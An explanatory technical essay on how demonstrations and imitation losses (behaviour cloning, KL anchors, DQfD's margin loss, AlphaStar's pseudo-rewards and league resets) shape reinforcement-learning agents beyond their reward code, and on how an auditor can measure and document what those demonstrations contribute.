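# Imitation losses combined with reinforcement learning: how demonstrations specify behaviour, and how to audit what they add

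## Why the reward function does not say everything an agent was trained to do

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Engineers often also train the agent on demonstrations, which are records of how people or an earlier controller acted in the same situations. DeepMind's Atari agent DQfD, its StarCraft II agent AlphaStar, and OpenAI's Minecraft agent VPT all learned from both. Because demonstrations enter training separately from the reward, they can change what the agent does without appearing in the code that computes the reward, so that code shows only part of what the agent was trained to do.

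### The basic terms, with a delivery robot

For example, a robot might carry a parcel from a depot to a customer. At the first corner it can turn into Mill Street or Canal Street, and either way it reaches the customer's door on the tenth step. The robot's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An untrained policy might give each street 50%. The *reward function* is the code that scores each step. In this example, it gives 1 when the robot hands over the parcel and 0 otherwise.

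Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the robot collects as much reward as possible over the whole trip. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, usually a little below 1, for each step of delay. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that an agent considers only the immediate reward when γ = 0 and gives later rewards more weight as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, a delivery on the tenth step is worth 0.99⁹, about 0.91, to a robot standing at the corner.

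That 0.91 is the *action value*, or Q-value, of turning into either street. An action value is the total future reward, discounted here, that the robot can expect after taking a given action in a given state. The robot has to learn action values from experience, and many methods do this with a *temporal-difference (TD) loss*. Suppose the robot estimates the value of turning into Mill Street at 0.50, but has already learned that the position one step along the street is worth 0.92. That estimate should equal the reward for the step (0) plus the discounted value of that position (0.99 × 0.92), which is 0.91. The TD loss penalises the gap of 0.41, usually by squaring it, and training shrinks the gap.

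*Behaviour cloning* needs no reward. Engineers record couriers (the *demonstrators*) at work and train the policy to predict what a courier did in each recorded situation. In the usual form, which *Score-Based Diffusion Policy Compatible with Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Transport* (2025) sets out, the loss is the average of −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives the recorded action a in situation s. If every courier took Mill Street at a certain corner, a policy that gives Mill Street a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 there, and the loss reaches zero only when that probability is 100%.

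The last tool is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log(p(z)/q(z)), summed over the possible outcomes z. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. If a policy produced by behaviour cloning takes Mill Street 90% of the time and Canal Street 10%, while the robot's current policy takes each half the time, then KL(current‖cloned) is 0.51 and KL(cloned‖current) is 0.37. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) defines the divergence as infinite whenever an outcome that is possible under p has zero probability under q. So if the cloned policy never took Canal Street, KL(current‖cloned) would be infinite, while KL(cloned‖current) would be only 0.69.

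Engineers use KL divergence to keep an agent's behaviour close to that of its demonstrators. They freeze the cloned policy as a *reference policy* and, during reinforcement learning, penalise the agent in proportion to its divergence from that reference. This penalty, called a *KL anchor*, is one example of an *imitation term*, which is any part of the training objective that pulls the policy towards demonstrated behaviour.

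### Identical reward code, different robots

Two robots are trained with the same reward function, one on demonstrations from couriers who always take Mill Street and the other on those from couriers who always take Canal Street. Both streets earn a reward of 0.91, so the imitation term determines the choice, and each robot takes the street its couriers took. The two reward files are identical, so an engineer could not predict either robot's route from them.

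The imitation term can outweigh a difference in reward as well as break ties. Suppose the city opens a footbridge that makes the Canal Street route one step shorter than the other, so that it earns a reward of 0.92 instead of 0.91. A robot is trained with a KL anchor, a penalty of 0.1 × KL(policy‖reference), and its reference policy takes Canal Street 10% of the time. Always taking Canal Street would raise the robot's reward by about 0.01 but add a penalty of 0.23. The robot will therefore keep using the longer street for most trips, and someone who read only its reward code could not tell why.

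A training setup's *implicit specification* is everything it trains an agent to do that is not stated in the reward function. Standard advice in the field encourages designers to create one. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto tell designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved" (quoted in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same textbook recommends putting knowledge about effective behaviour into the initial policy or the initial value estimates. A team that follows this advice deliberately leaves part of its instructions out of the reward function.

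Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, tested a case very close to the two-robot one. Ten simulated agents moved around a grid, earning 1 for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs with this reward, some groups settled on driving on the left and others on the right, so the reward did not determine the side. An agent from a left-driving group earned less when placed among nine right-drivers. The researchers then added a behaviour-cloning loss on just 20 observed actions, two from each member of an existing group, which was enough to make a new agent drive on that group's side. Behaviour cloning on the same 20 actions without the reward did not produce a competent driver.

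### What a demonstration can carry

A courier's record shows what the courier did in each situation but not why, and the same entry, "turned into Mill Street", is compatible with quite different reasons.

The couriers may take Mill Street because it has the only kerb that wheels can climb. That is a skill worth copying, since a robot exploring on its own would take weeks to find the kerb. Or they may take it out of harmless habit, because they like the bakery there. They may be making an error, avoiding roadworks on Canal Street that ended last year, in which case the robot copies a pointless detour. Or they may be following an unwritten norm of staying off Canal Street when children come out of the school there. The designer would want the robot to follow that norm too, but never thought to put it in the reward.

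That last case matters most for safety, because a reward function that omits a consideration "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. The phrase comes from earlier work, and Knox, Allievi and Banzhaf (2023) repeat it in the journal version of the driving study. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot rewarded for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. Its designer tested it only on lawns and dirt paths and did not think of lava, so the robot drives straight through lava when it meets some. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. Demonstrations are also evidence of what the designer wants, though they include habits and errors.

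Skill is the easiest of the four to document. In another of Lerer and Peysakhovich's games, two agents could each collect plants worth 1, or catch a stag worth 5 to both if they stepped on it together. Agents that trained on the reward alone did not discover joint hunting in any run. Agents that also trained on a moderate number of hunters' actions often did, and they earned more, so imitation helped them do better on the written reward.

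Simulated driving is the clearest recent case for norms. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained cars with a deliberately simple reward: 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They trained some cars on this reward alone and others with a KL anchor to a policy cloned from human drivers. They tested both among road users that replayed recorded human trajectories. An anchor built from 30 minutes of human driving reduced the share of test drives with an at-fault collision from 2.1% to 0.7%. The anchored cars kept a greater distance, yielded at intersections and did not cut in. They also took an average of 64 steps to finish a drive, against 38 for the others. The reward has no term for yielding or for a slower pace, and discounting, if anything, favours finishing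 sooner.

The same anchor also made some results worse. The share of drives in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, although the reward penalises exactly that. With only 10 minutes of human data, collisions of all kinds were more frequent than with none (3.9% against 2.7%). The human drivers may not have been at fault. A policy cloned from so little data copies its demonstrators poorly, and anchoring to it passes on the copying errors as well as the drivers' own mistakes. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far their results depend on the quality of the cloned policy.

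### The auditor's question

An auditor here is anyone who has to work out which parts of a finished policy came from imitation and which from the reward. The *contribution* of a training signal is the change in a stated behaviour when engineers remove or replace that signal and keep the rest of the training the same.

By this definition, the 30-minute anchor contributed a 1.4-percentage-point decrease in at-fault collisions, a 0.8-point increase in leaving the road, and almost no change in progress along the route, which was close to 100% with or without it. These figures describe one anchor in one set of agents. Averaging them would not show how much of the car's driving is imitation, because they differ in sign and size.

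The estimate of what demonstrations contribute depends on what the auditor compares the robot with. Suppose the original robot, trained with two equally long streets and couriers who favour Mill Street, now takes Mill Street on every trip. If the engineers retrain it many times without any couriers, perhaps half of the new robots will settle on Mill Street by chance, and the couriers' contribution is 50 percentage points. If the engineers instead retrain it with couriers who favour Canal Street, none will settle on Mill Street, and the contribution is 100 points. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the effect of removing demonstrations, while the second measures how far the choice of demonstrator controls the route.

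The contributions of demonstrations and reward can't be treated as shares of a behaviour. For example, a customer's door might be so hard to find that a robot trained only on reward never delivers a parcel there, while a robot trained only to copy couriers delivers 60% of its parcels and a robot trained on both signals delivers 99%. Removing the demonstrations from the last robot's training lowers its delivery rate by 99 points, and removing the reward lowers it by 39. These sum to 138 because the 39 points that require both signals are counted twice. The question "How much of the agent is imitation?" can therefore be answered only for a specific behaviour and comparison, and the answer is a difference between two agents rather than a fraction of one.

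Measuring what a KL anchor adds requires holding the rest of the training setup fixed, which is difficult. Cornelisse and colleagues point to an earlier driving system whose makers used a KL anchor but also filled the training streets with pedestrians and cyclists replayed from human recordings. Both the anchor and the replayed road users exposed the agent to human behaviour, so we cannot tell from its results what the anchor did alone. To avoid this problem, Cornelisse and colleagues had the learning policy control every road user in their own training.

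### How well engineers document the written part

All of this is harder because the reward itself is often poorly documented, although the best-known evidence for this is now somewhat old. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied 10 of them closely. Only one of the 10 thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions (the rules for when a drive ends) and time-step duration. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to write to the authors. Eight author groups explained how they had arrived at their reward, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at what it did, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied.

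Nine of the 10 reward functions allowed a simple check, and seven of those nine scored a drive that crashes halfway higher than a car that stays parked. In the 2023 version, Knox and colleagues also judge that all 10 lack at least one consideration that driving requires, though they call this judgement highly subjective.

This is a small sample from one field, and its papers date from 2021 or before. Later work is more about how people design rewards than how fully they report them, but it suggests that the habit is general. Booth and colleagues found that 22 of 24 expert practitioners had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They also gave 30 experts a task in a simple grid world, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one the task called for. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 11 practitioners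 tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Those who worked unaided changed the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. Those who saw a running score of how well the reward matched an expert's preferences made 44 changes, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. The groups had only five and six people, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

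Language models now do much of the work of designing rewards, but the procedure has not changed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes reward code, trains a policy on it, examines the result and revises the code. Of 30 design choices in such systems, only four clearly helped. High scores also did not guarantee the intended behaviour. Of 67 policies trained on simulated humanoid tasks, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two raters are few, but a scripted figure that hopped along facing backwards earned a comparable score, so the reward almost certainly omits something. The paper notes that task descriptions usually leave out much of how a task should be done.

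Designers who tune a reward by trial and error while an imitation term is active may leave out of the reward what the demonstrations already teach. A designer who sees the robot avoid the school at closing time has no reason to add a term for it, and may never learn that the couriers' records, not the reward, keep the robot away. The tuning also complicates the obvious test, an *ablation*, in which engineers retrain the agent with one component removed. Booth and colleagues warn that designers can fit a reward to the algorithm they tuned it with. A drop in performance after an ablation may then show only that the reward doesn't suit the remaining components. An auditor who removes the demonstrations and sees the robot fail therefore needs to know whether the designers tuned the reward with those demonstrations in place.

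## Listing every route by which demonstrations enter training: AlphaStar

Before removing demonstrations from an agent's training, an auditor must list every route by which they entered. Reading the loss function alone would miss several routes, so the auditor starts with the recordings and follows them forward. Later stages of training may use the recordings themselves or something computed from them, such as the weights of a cloned policy or a file of statistics. The list is complete when the auditor has found every piece of code that loads either.

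AlphaStar is a good agent to practise on because its task reward is simple. It plays StarCraft II, a real-time game in which two players gather resources, put up buildings, produce armies and try to destroy each other's bases. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes an undiscounted reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. This reward doesn't specify how to play, and almost all of the more detailed guidance came from recordings of human games.

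### Human data before reinforcement learning

DeepMind trained its first policies on 971,000 recorded games by players with a matchmaking rating above 3,500, the top 22% of players. It then fine-tuned them on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. Fine-tuning raised the win rate against the built-in "Elite" opponent from 87% to 96% when both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races.

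Each filter determines whose play the policy copies. Filtering for wins also introduces the reward into the imitation data, because match results are used to select the games the policy is cloned from before reinforcement learning begins. An auditor who attributes everything in the cloned policy to imitation will therefore mistake some of the reward's effects for effects of imitation.

The choice of filter can matter more than the number of games. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar StarCraft II agent and compares two policies, one trained on 15,579 games by players rated above 4,300 and the other on 17,173 games by players rated above 5,300. The second reached a peak win rate of about 85% against the Elite opponent, roughly 10 points higher than the first. With the lower rating threshold and the same training settings, increasing the number of games from 4,638 to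 105,034 hardly changed the peak, although the large dataset did help with a larger batch size. These win rates measure strength against one scripted opponent, so they don't show which habits each filter let into the training data.

Supervised learning trained AlphaStar's policy to predict every part of a human player's action: the type of command, the units selected, the target, whether to repeat the command, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. The policy therefore learned the pace of human play as well as its tactics.

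Every agent then started reinforcement learning from the supervised weights. Later updates can overwrite them, but the starting point still affects what the agent is likely to discover. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it will lose more often, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of well-chosen steps needed to use them well. Without human examples, training on the win-loss reward would probably teach such a policy to avoid aircraft permanently.

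Human data also affected the design of the network. Vinyals and colleagues chose and tuned its components based on how well they performed in supervised learning. This influence does not appear in the loss function or the reward code.

### Human data during reinforcement learning

Throughout reinforcement learning, AlphaStar's loss included a KL penalty for diverging from the supervised policy. DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), explains this as a way to bias exploration towards human strategies. But the penalty applies whenever the agent's action probabilities differ from the supervised policy's, whether or not the difference is related to exploration, so it can preserve useless habits as well as useful strategies.

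Demonstrations also enter training through a strategy statistic, z. From each recorded game, DeepMind extracted the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, and which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game. The policy receives z as an extra input, so the same network can play in different styles depending on which human game supplied z. During supervised learning, DeepMind set z to zero 10% of the time, so the network also learned to play without a prescribed strategy. DeepMind evaluated AlphaStar against people in this unconditioned mode, so an auditor who examined only those games would see no sign of z.

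To make the main agents follow z, Vinyals and colleagues added *pseudo-rewards*, extra rewards on top of the match result. One depends on the edit distance between the agent's build order and the human one, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. Suppose the human built a Pylon, a Gateway, an Assimilator and a Cybernetics Core, while the agent built a Pylon, two Gateways and a Cybernetics Core. One substitution makes the lists match, so the distance is 1. The other pseudo-reward uses the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two lists of equal length differ. If the human game included Stalkers but no Phoenixes, and the agent's game included Phoenixes but no Stalkers, those two entries would add 2 to the distance. Each type is active with a probability of 25%.

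The pseudo-rewards are a form of imitation even though they are in the reward code, so an auditor who sorted AlphaStar's training signals by file would misclassify them. A better test is whether a reward term's value would change if the engineers swapped in different demonstrations. The build-order term's value would change, because its target comes from a human game. The match result is a task reward, because a win is worth 1 whichever demonstrations are used. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement, mentions that some agents in the first version had an incentive to build more of a particular unit. That incentive also concerns how to play, but it is not imitation, because it expresses a designer's preference and needs no demonstrations.

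In the remaining routes, demonstrations influence AlphaStar through its opponents. DeepMind trained its agents in a *league*, a growing population that eventually contained almost 900 players. Three main agents, one for each race, learned to beat everyone in the league. Nine exploiter agents looked for weaknesses, either in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter that targets the main agents resets to the supervised weights each time it adds a copy of itself to the league. One that targets the whole league has a 25% chance of resetting each time, and main agents never reset. Each reset restarts the search from human-like play, so the exploiters are most likely to find attacks that can be reached from there.

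Even without resets, every player in the league descends from a supervised policy. If engineers retrained a main agent from random weights, with no anchor, z or pseudo-rewards, but kept the old league as its opponents, the agent would still learn to beat players that had learned from people. The driving system with replayed pedestrians, which Cornelisse and colleagues criticised, had the same problem. Human data also entered one of AlphaStar's robustness tests. Vinyals and colleagues tested the main agents against 17 strategies, produced by training opponents with z fixed to a hand-picked set.

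The table shows when each route acts and the traces that an ordinary implementation would leave.

| Route | When it acts | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of recorded games | Before training, with effects on every other route | Data-loading scripts: rating threshold, game version, filter for wins |
| Network design | Before training | Records of earlier experiments |
| Initial weights | Once, at the start | The checkpoint file that training loads at step zero |
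| KL anchor | Throughout | An extra loss term, a second frozen network, a logged KL curve |
| Strategy statistic z | Throughout, but switched off in some games | An extra network input and a file of statistics from human games |
| Pseudo-rewards | Throughout, in a share of main agents' training | Reward code, and a separate value function for each pseudo-reward |
| Exploiter resets | Repeatedly | Reset events in the league's log |
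| Opponents | Throughout | Matchmaking records and the ancestry of each player |

An inventory shows where human data could have affected the agent, but not how much it did. AlphaStar's overall loss is a weighted sum of terms for the match result, the pseudo-rewards, the KL anchor and an entropy bonus that keeps the policy from becoming too predictable. In experiments, removing some of the human-data routes made the agent much weaker, but an auditor might also ask how those routes affected other aspects of its behaviour.

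### An unwritten rule: "because of the human prior"

DeepMind enforced some limits on AlphaStar in code. In the version that Vinyals and colleagues describe, a monitoring layer allows at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, and a camera limits most detailed information to one part of the map at a time. The interface still gives the agent two advantages over people. It can target locations outside the camera view more accurately, and it can select any set of units anywhere on the map, which people can do less flexibly, using groups they have assigned to keys.

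Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent "does not seem to exploit these extra capabilities", which they attribute to "the human prior", meaning what it learned from human games. If they are right, only imitation keeps the agent from using these capabilities to win, since the reward and the interface would both allow it.

Their evidence for the remark is a statement by Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who advised DeepMind on the restrictions and is a co-author of the paper. Wünsch found the agent's play fair and free of unrealistic capabilities. His expert opinion is relevant, but he was involved in the project, and his statement doesn't mention off-camera aiming or unit selection. It partly supports the claim that the agent doesn't exploit its advantages, but not the claim about why. Vinyals and colleagues also found that supervised agents played worse with the camera than without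 it. That result shows the value of seeing the whole map, but not how reinforcement learning affects the agent's use of the two remaining advantages.

The January version of AlphaStar provides evidence on both sides. In its first ten matches against professionals, it had no camera and could observe all visible units at once. DeepMind nevertheless found that it "switched context" about 30 times a minute, much like its human opponents, as one would expect if it had kept a human habit of attending to one place at a time. But Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that the same version used its view of the whole map to great effect in five games against the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, controlling units in distant places simultaneously. That version had also started from human games and trained with a form of policy distillation, a method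 for pulling one policy towards another. Human data therefore did not stop it from exploiting at least this superhuman ability, so the remark about the later version needs more support.

The later version's restraint may have other explanations. The two advantages may help little, the agent may never have discovered how to use them, or the limit on actions may leave too few to spare for them.

The easiest test would use public data. DeepMind released recordings of all the games the later version of AlphaStar played online, including 30 per race by the supervised policy alone and 30 per race by the final agent. An auditor could count how often each aims precisely at points outside the camera view or selects units in ways a person could not. If the final agent does these things much more often than the supervised policy, the remark is wrong. If both rarely do them, the auditor still has to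 find the cause.

To test whether the anchor keeps the agent from using the extra abilities, engineers could continue training two copies of the final agent, one with the anchor and one without. If only the copy without the anchor begins to use the abilities, the anchor was preventing their use. If neither copy does, the abilities may be useless or merely undiscovered. Training a third copy with a temporary bonus for using them would help to tell which. Engineers could then remove the bonus and see whether the agent keeps using the abilities to win.

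How strongly a KL penalty toward the supervised policy preserves such a rule depends on the order of the divergence's arguments. Suppose the supervised policy gives an inhuman selection a probability of 0.1% in some situation, and the agent raises this to 50%. KL(agent‖supervised) is then 2.76, while KL(supervised‖agent) is only 0.69. With the same coefficient, the first order penalises the change four times as heavily as the second. An auditor therefore needs the code that computes the penalty, since "KL loss" could mean either order.

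A rule's source also affects how long it will last. To remove AlphaStar's limit on actions, engineers would have to delete code whose purpose is obvious. But if they removed the anchor to make the agent stronger, they might also remove a restraint on how it uses the interface, and they couldn't tell this from the code.

### Did AlphaStar learn redundant clicking from people?

StarCraft players often issue commands that have no effect, such as ordering a unit to the same spot several times. After DeepMind announced AlphaStar's first matches against professionals in January 2019, some observers suspected that the agent had learned this habit from its human data. Aleksi Pietikäinen went further in an essay that Boing Boing quoted, arguing that the agent could not unlearn the habit and that DeepMind therefore could not limit it to human speed. A reader pointed out in the Boing Boing forum discussion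 *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all* that Pietikäinen had called part of his argument "pure speculation".

The more modest claim has better support. AlphaStar's developers said publicly that January that their agents often issued redundant move commands and flicked the camera about early in the game, and that this might come from imitation. They knew the system better than anyone, but they were explaining something they had noticed, not reporting an experiment. However, DeepMind's announcement of the matches also said that AlphaStar took fewer actions than either professional, averaging about 280 per minute, "in part" because it had learned from human games.

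Korzekwa examined the recordings and found no redundant clicking in AlphaStar's fastest moments, so redundant clicks were not what made it so fast in battle. In the five games against Komincz, the agent averaged more than 400 actions per minute over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, all with precise and useful commands. Komincz reached his own peaks early in the game, by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. Korzekwa's finding is consistent with the developers' account, which described what the agents did at other times.

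A commenter in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a discussion of Pietikäinen's essay, described a version of the argument that could still hold despite this finding. The agent might have begun with redundant clicks, which led DeepMind to set a generous limit on actions, and later learned to use the same limit for useful actions. No published evidence shows that this happened.

The developers gave a simpler account of the limit, saying they took its values, including a maximum of 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, from human statistics. In Korzekwa's sample, professionals often reached 550 to 600 outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 during it. A limit based on overall human speed would let an agent that wastes no clicks fight faster than a person can. Human clicking habits may therefore have made AlphaStar faster in combat, through the limit, even if it had never copied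 a redundant click. An inventory should therefore include limits and thresholds that engineers calculated from human behaviour.

AlphaStar plausibly learned some redundant clicking from people, but no one has demonstrated it. Engineers could test this by deleting ineffective commands from the human recordings, retraining the agent and counting its ineffective commands again. For the later version, an auditor could also compare the supervised and final agents' online games, because a habit that came from people should already appear in the supervised agent's games.

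### The records to request

The AlphaStar inventory suggests what an auditor should request from any team that combines imitation with reinforcement learning:

- **Demonstration source and filters.** The auditor needs to know who the demonstrators were, when they acted, which recordings the team discarded and whether it selected them by outcome.
- **Reference checkpoint.** This is the exact file of frozen weights, with a record of the data that produced it. The initial weights may be a different file.
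- **Coefficient schedules.** These give the weight of every loss term at each stage of training. The logged size of each term matters too, because a large coefficient on a tiny divergence has little effect.
- **Sampling ratios.** For AlphaStar, these include how often z was zero, how often each pseudo-reward was active and how often an agent met each kind of opponent. Other agents keep demonstrations in memory and mix them with their own experience, in which case the auditor needs the proportions.
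- **Resets.** The log should show which agent returned to which weights, and when.
- **Other quantities derived from human data.** Examples are targets for pseudo-rewards, limits on speed and opponents used in tests.

Vinyals and colleagues document much of this unusually well. Their paper gives the filters, reset probabilities and matchmaking proportions, and refers readers to supplementary files for pseudocode and hyperparameters. But the information is spread over several documents, and readers have to know that a route exists before they can look for it.

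A standard form could help developers list the routes by which demonstrations enter training. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers keep a public, regularly updated account of what a system optimises and why. It lists behaviour cloning among the tools practitioners use to design rewards, and warns that the variety of such tools has outpaced understanding of their effects. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turns the proposal into a six-part template covering the system's details, purpose, effects on institutions, implementation, evaluation and maintenance.

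Several of the template's questions would bring out parts of the AlphaStar inventory. They cover how developers scaled multiple reward terms into one loss, whether they filtered or reweighted data, and whether any "engineering tricks", such as the initialisation of the model, had a surprisingly strong effect. But the template has no field for a reference policy, a schedule of KL coefficients or resets, so a developer could answer every question truthfully without mentioning the anchor. These fields are probably missing because the template is mainly meant for deployed systems that change through feedback, such as chatbots and recommendation systems, and for the people they affect. They would be easy to add to the implementation section.

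The template also includes a changelog of what developers revised and why, which a list of training files does not contain. An auditor needs this history to find out whether a team tuned its reward while the demonstrations were already in place.

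## How an imitation loss changes the values an agent learns: DQfD and its successors

DeepMind's Atari agent DQfD estimates an action value for each available action and has no separate policy network. It takes the action with the highest value, except for the 1% of moves it makes at random. Imitation can therefore change its behaviour only by changing those values.

### How DQfD learns

In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (DQfD), Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) had a person play each of 42 Atari games three to twelve times. They recorded between 5,574 and 75,472 *transitions* per game, each consisting of a situation, the player's action, the reward that followed and the next situation. DQfD keeps these transitions in its *replay buffer*, the memory from which training draws small batches, and makes 750,000 updates on them before it starts playing.

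TD losses alone would not work for this pretraining. Suppose every recorded courier in the delivery example turned into Mill Street, and the untrained network happens to value Canal Street at 3.0, more than any delivery can earn. Nothing in the recordings corrects that value, because no courier took Canal Street. The TD loss uses the highest value at the corner to set the target for the step before, so the network would learn that reaching the corner is worth almost 3, and the error would spread back along the route.

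DQfD therefore adds a *large-margin loss* on the demonstrator's actions:

J_E(Q) = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action in situation s, and l(a_E, a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other action. The loss is zero only when the demonstrated action's value is at least 0.8 higher than that of every alternative. If the network assigns a value of 2.0 to the demonstrated action and 2.3 to the best alternative, the loss is 2.3 + 0.8 − 2.0 = 1.1.

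Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- **One-step TD loss, weight 1.** This is the ordinary TD loss.
- **Ten-step TD loss, weight 1.** Its target adds up ten steps of reward before relying on an estimated value, so a reward affects the values of earlier actions sooner.
- **Margin loss, weight 1.**
- **L2 regularisation, weight 0.00001.** This penalises large network weights, to keep the network from memorising a small set of demonstrations.

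After pretraining, the agent plays and adds its own transitions to the buffer. Once the buffer is full, new transitions overwrite the agent's oldest ones but never the demonstrations. The margin loss applies only to demonstrations, and it keeps its full weight until training ends.

DQfD also samples demonstrations more often than uniform sampling would. The chance of drawing a transition is proportional to (|δ| + ε)^0.4, where δ is its latest TD error and ε is a constant, 1.0 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the agent's own transitions. If a demonstration and one of the agent's own transitions both have an error of 1, DQfD is 1.3 times as likely to draw the demonstration. If both errors are 0, it is 16 times as likely. The larger ε therefore has the most effect when the network already predicts well.

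However, the algorithm gives less weight to updates from transitions it samples often. This correction grows during training, and at full strength it cancels the effect of the extra sampling on average. To tell how strongly the demonstrations influence learning, an auditor therefore needs the correction's schedule as well as the two values of ε.

DQfD's reward also differs from the game's score. Earlier Atari agents learned from rewards clipped to 1, which gave them no reason to prefer 25,000 points to 10 in Private Eye. DQfD learns from sign(r) × log(1 + |r|), where r is the reward in points. With natural logarithms, 10 points become 2.4 and 25,000 points become 10.1.

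This is closer to what the human player was pursuing, but it still changes which play is best. Before discounting, ten rewards of 10 points are worth 24 to the agent, while a single reward of 1,000 points is worth only 6.9. An agent that collects small prizes and ignores a large one may be maximising its reward, and an auditor who judges its play by the game score could wrongly blame the demonstrations.

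### How the margin loss can reverse a preference

Suppose that in one situation the demonstrated action is worth 2.0 and another action is worth 2.3. To simplify calculating what DQfD would learn, we assume that the network can adjust the two values separately and that the TD losses have the true values as fixed targets. We also assume that training samples both actions equally often, drawing the demonstrated one from the demonstrations and the better one from the agent's own play, and we ignore the tiny L2 term.

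Call the learned values Q_E for the demonstrated action and Q_B for the better one. For one sample of each, the total loss is

2(Q_E − 2.0)² + 2(Q_B − 2.3)² + (Q_B + 0.8 − Q_E).

The loss has factors of 2 because two TD losses, each with weight 1, apply to every sample. Training settles where the slope of this loss is zero for both values. For the demonstrated action, 4(Q_E − 2.0) = 1, so Q_E = 2.25. For the better action, 4(2.3 − Q_B) = 1, so Q_B = 2.05. The agent now takes the demonstrated action, although the better action's return is 0.3 higher.

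The margin loss has a constant gradient, while the gradient of the TD losses grows as a value moves away from its true value, so the two balance when each value is off by 0.25. The two shifts add up to 0.5, so under these assumptions the margin loss can reverse any preference smaller than 0.5. On DQfD's logarithmic scale, that is enough to make the agent choose a demonstrated action with an immediate reward of 100 points over an alternative with a reward of up to about 165.

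If the margin were reduced from 0.8 to 0.1, the values would settle at 2.2 and 2.1, and the agent would still choose the demonstrated action. The margin sets how much higher that action's value must be, but the loss weights and the sampling determine whether it becomes higher at all. An auditor should therefore ask for the weight of the margin loss as well as the margin. Halving the weight would halve both shifts and reduce the largest gap the loss can reverse to 0.25.

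The agent's own play weakens the effect because it adds transitions to which only the TD losses apply. If training draws x samples of the demonstrated action and y samples of the better one for each use of the margin loss, that loss raises the demonstrated action's value by 1/(4x) and lowers the better action's value by 1/(4y). The largest gap it can reverse is the sum of these two shifts. With x and y both at 10, the sum is 0.05. The demonstrated action's value settles at 2.025 and the better action's at 2.275, so the agent takes the better action.

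But this correction requires the agent to try the better action, which it rarely does while it ranks that action lower. If 1% of its moves are random and it has 18 actions, it will try any particular action by chance about once in 1,800 decisions. If training draws only one sample of the better action for every four uses of the margin loss, the largest reversible gap rises above 1.0. A preference learned from the demonstrations can therefore persist because it keeps the agent from gathering evidence against it.

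After such training, the learned Q-values no longer measure reward alone. An auditor who read the values 2.25 and 2.05 would conclude that the demonstrated action earns 0.20 more reward than the other, when it earns 0.30 less. In a full game, the distortion also spreads to earlier decisions, because the targets depend partly on learned values. The target for the previous situation includes the inflated value of 2.25, although the agent will then collect only 2.0.

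The auditor could find out what the reward favours by having the frozen agent take each action many times and averaging the discounted reward that follows. These averages will differ somewhat from the network's values even without demonstrations, since ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate. Repeating the measurement on an agent trained without the margin loss would show how much difference to expect without it.

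### What happened in 42 games

DQfD beat the demonstrator's worst score in 29 of the 42 games and their best score in 14, so the margin loss did not always limit the agent to the demonstrator's level. In the first million steps, it outscored a similar agent trained without demonstrations in 41 games. Hester and colleagues stress this early advantage because millions of steps of poor control would be unacceptable in a robot or a data centre.

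The full scores, taken from each agent's best period of three million steps, are more mixed. The agent without demonstrations scores higher in 22 of the 42 games, though often only slightly. The table below shows five of the games, with scores averaged over four training runs.

| Game | Best human attempt | DQfD | No demonstrations | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
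| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Road Runner | 20,200 | 50,200 | 51,688 | 8,795 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 |

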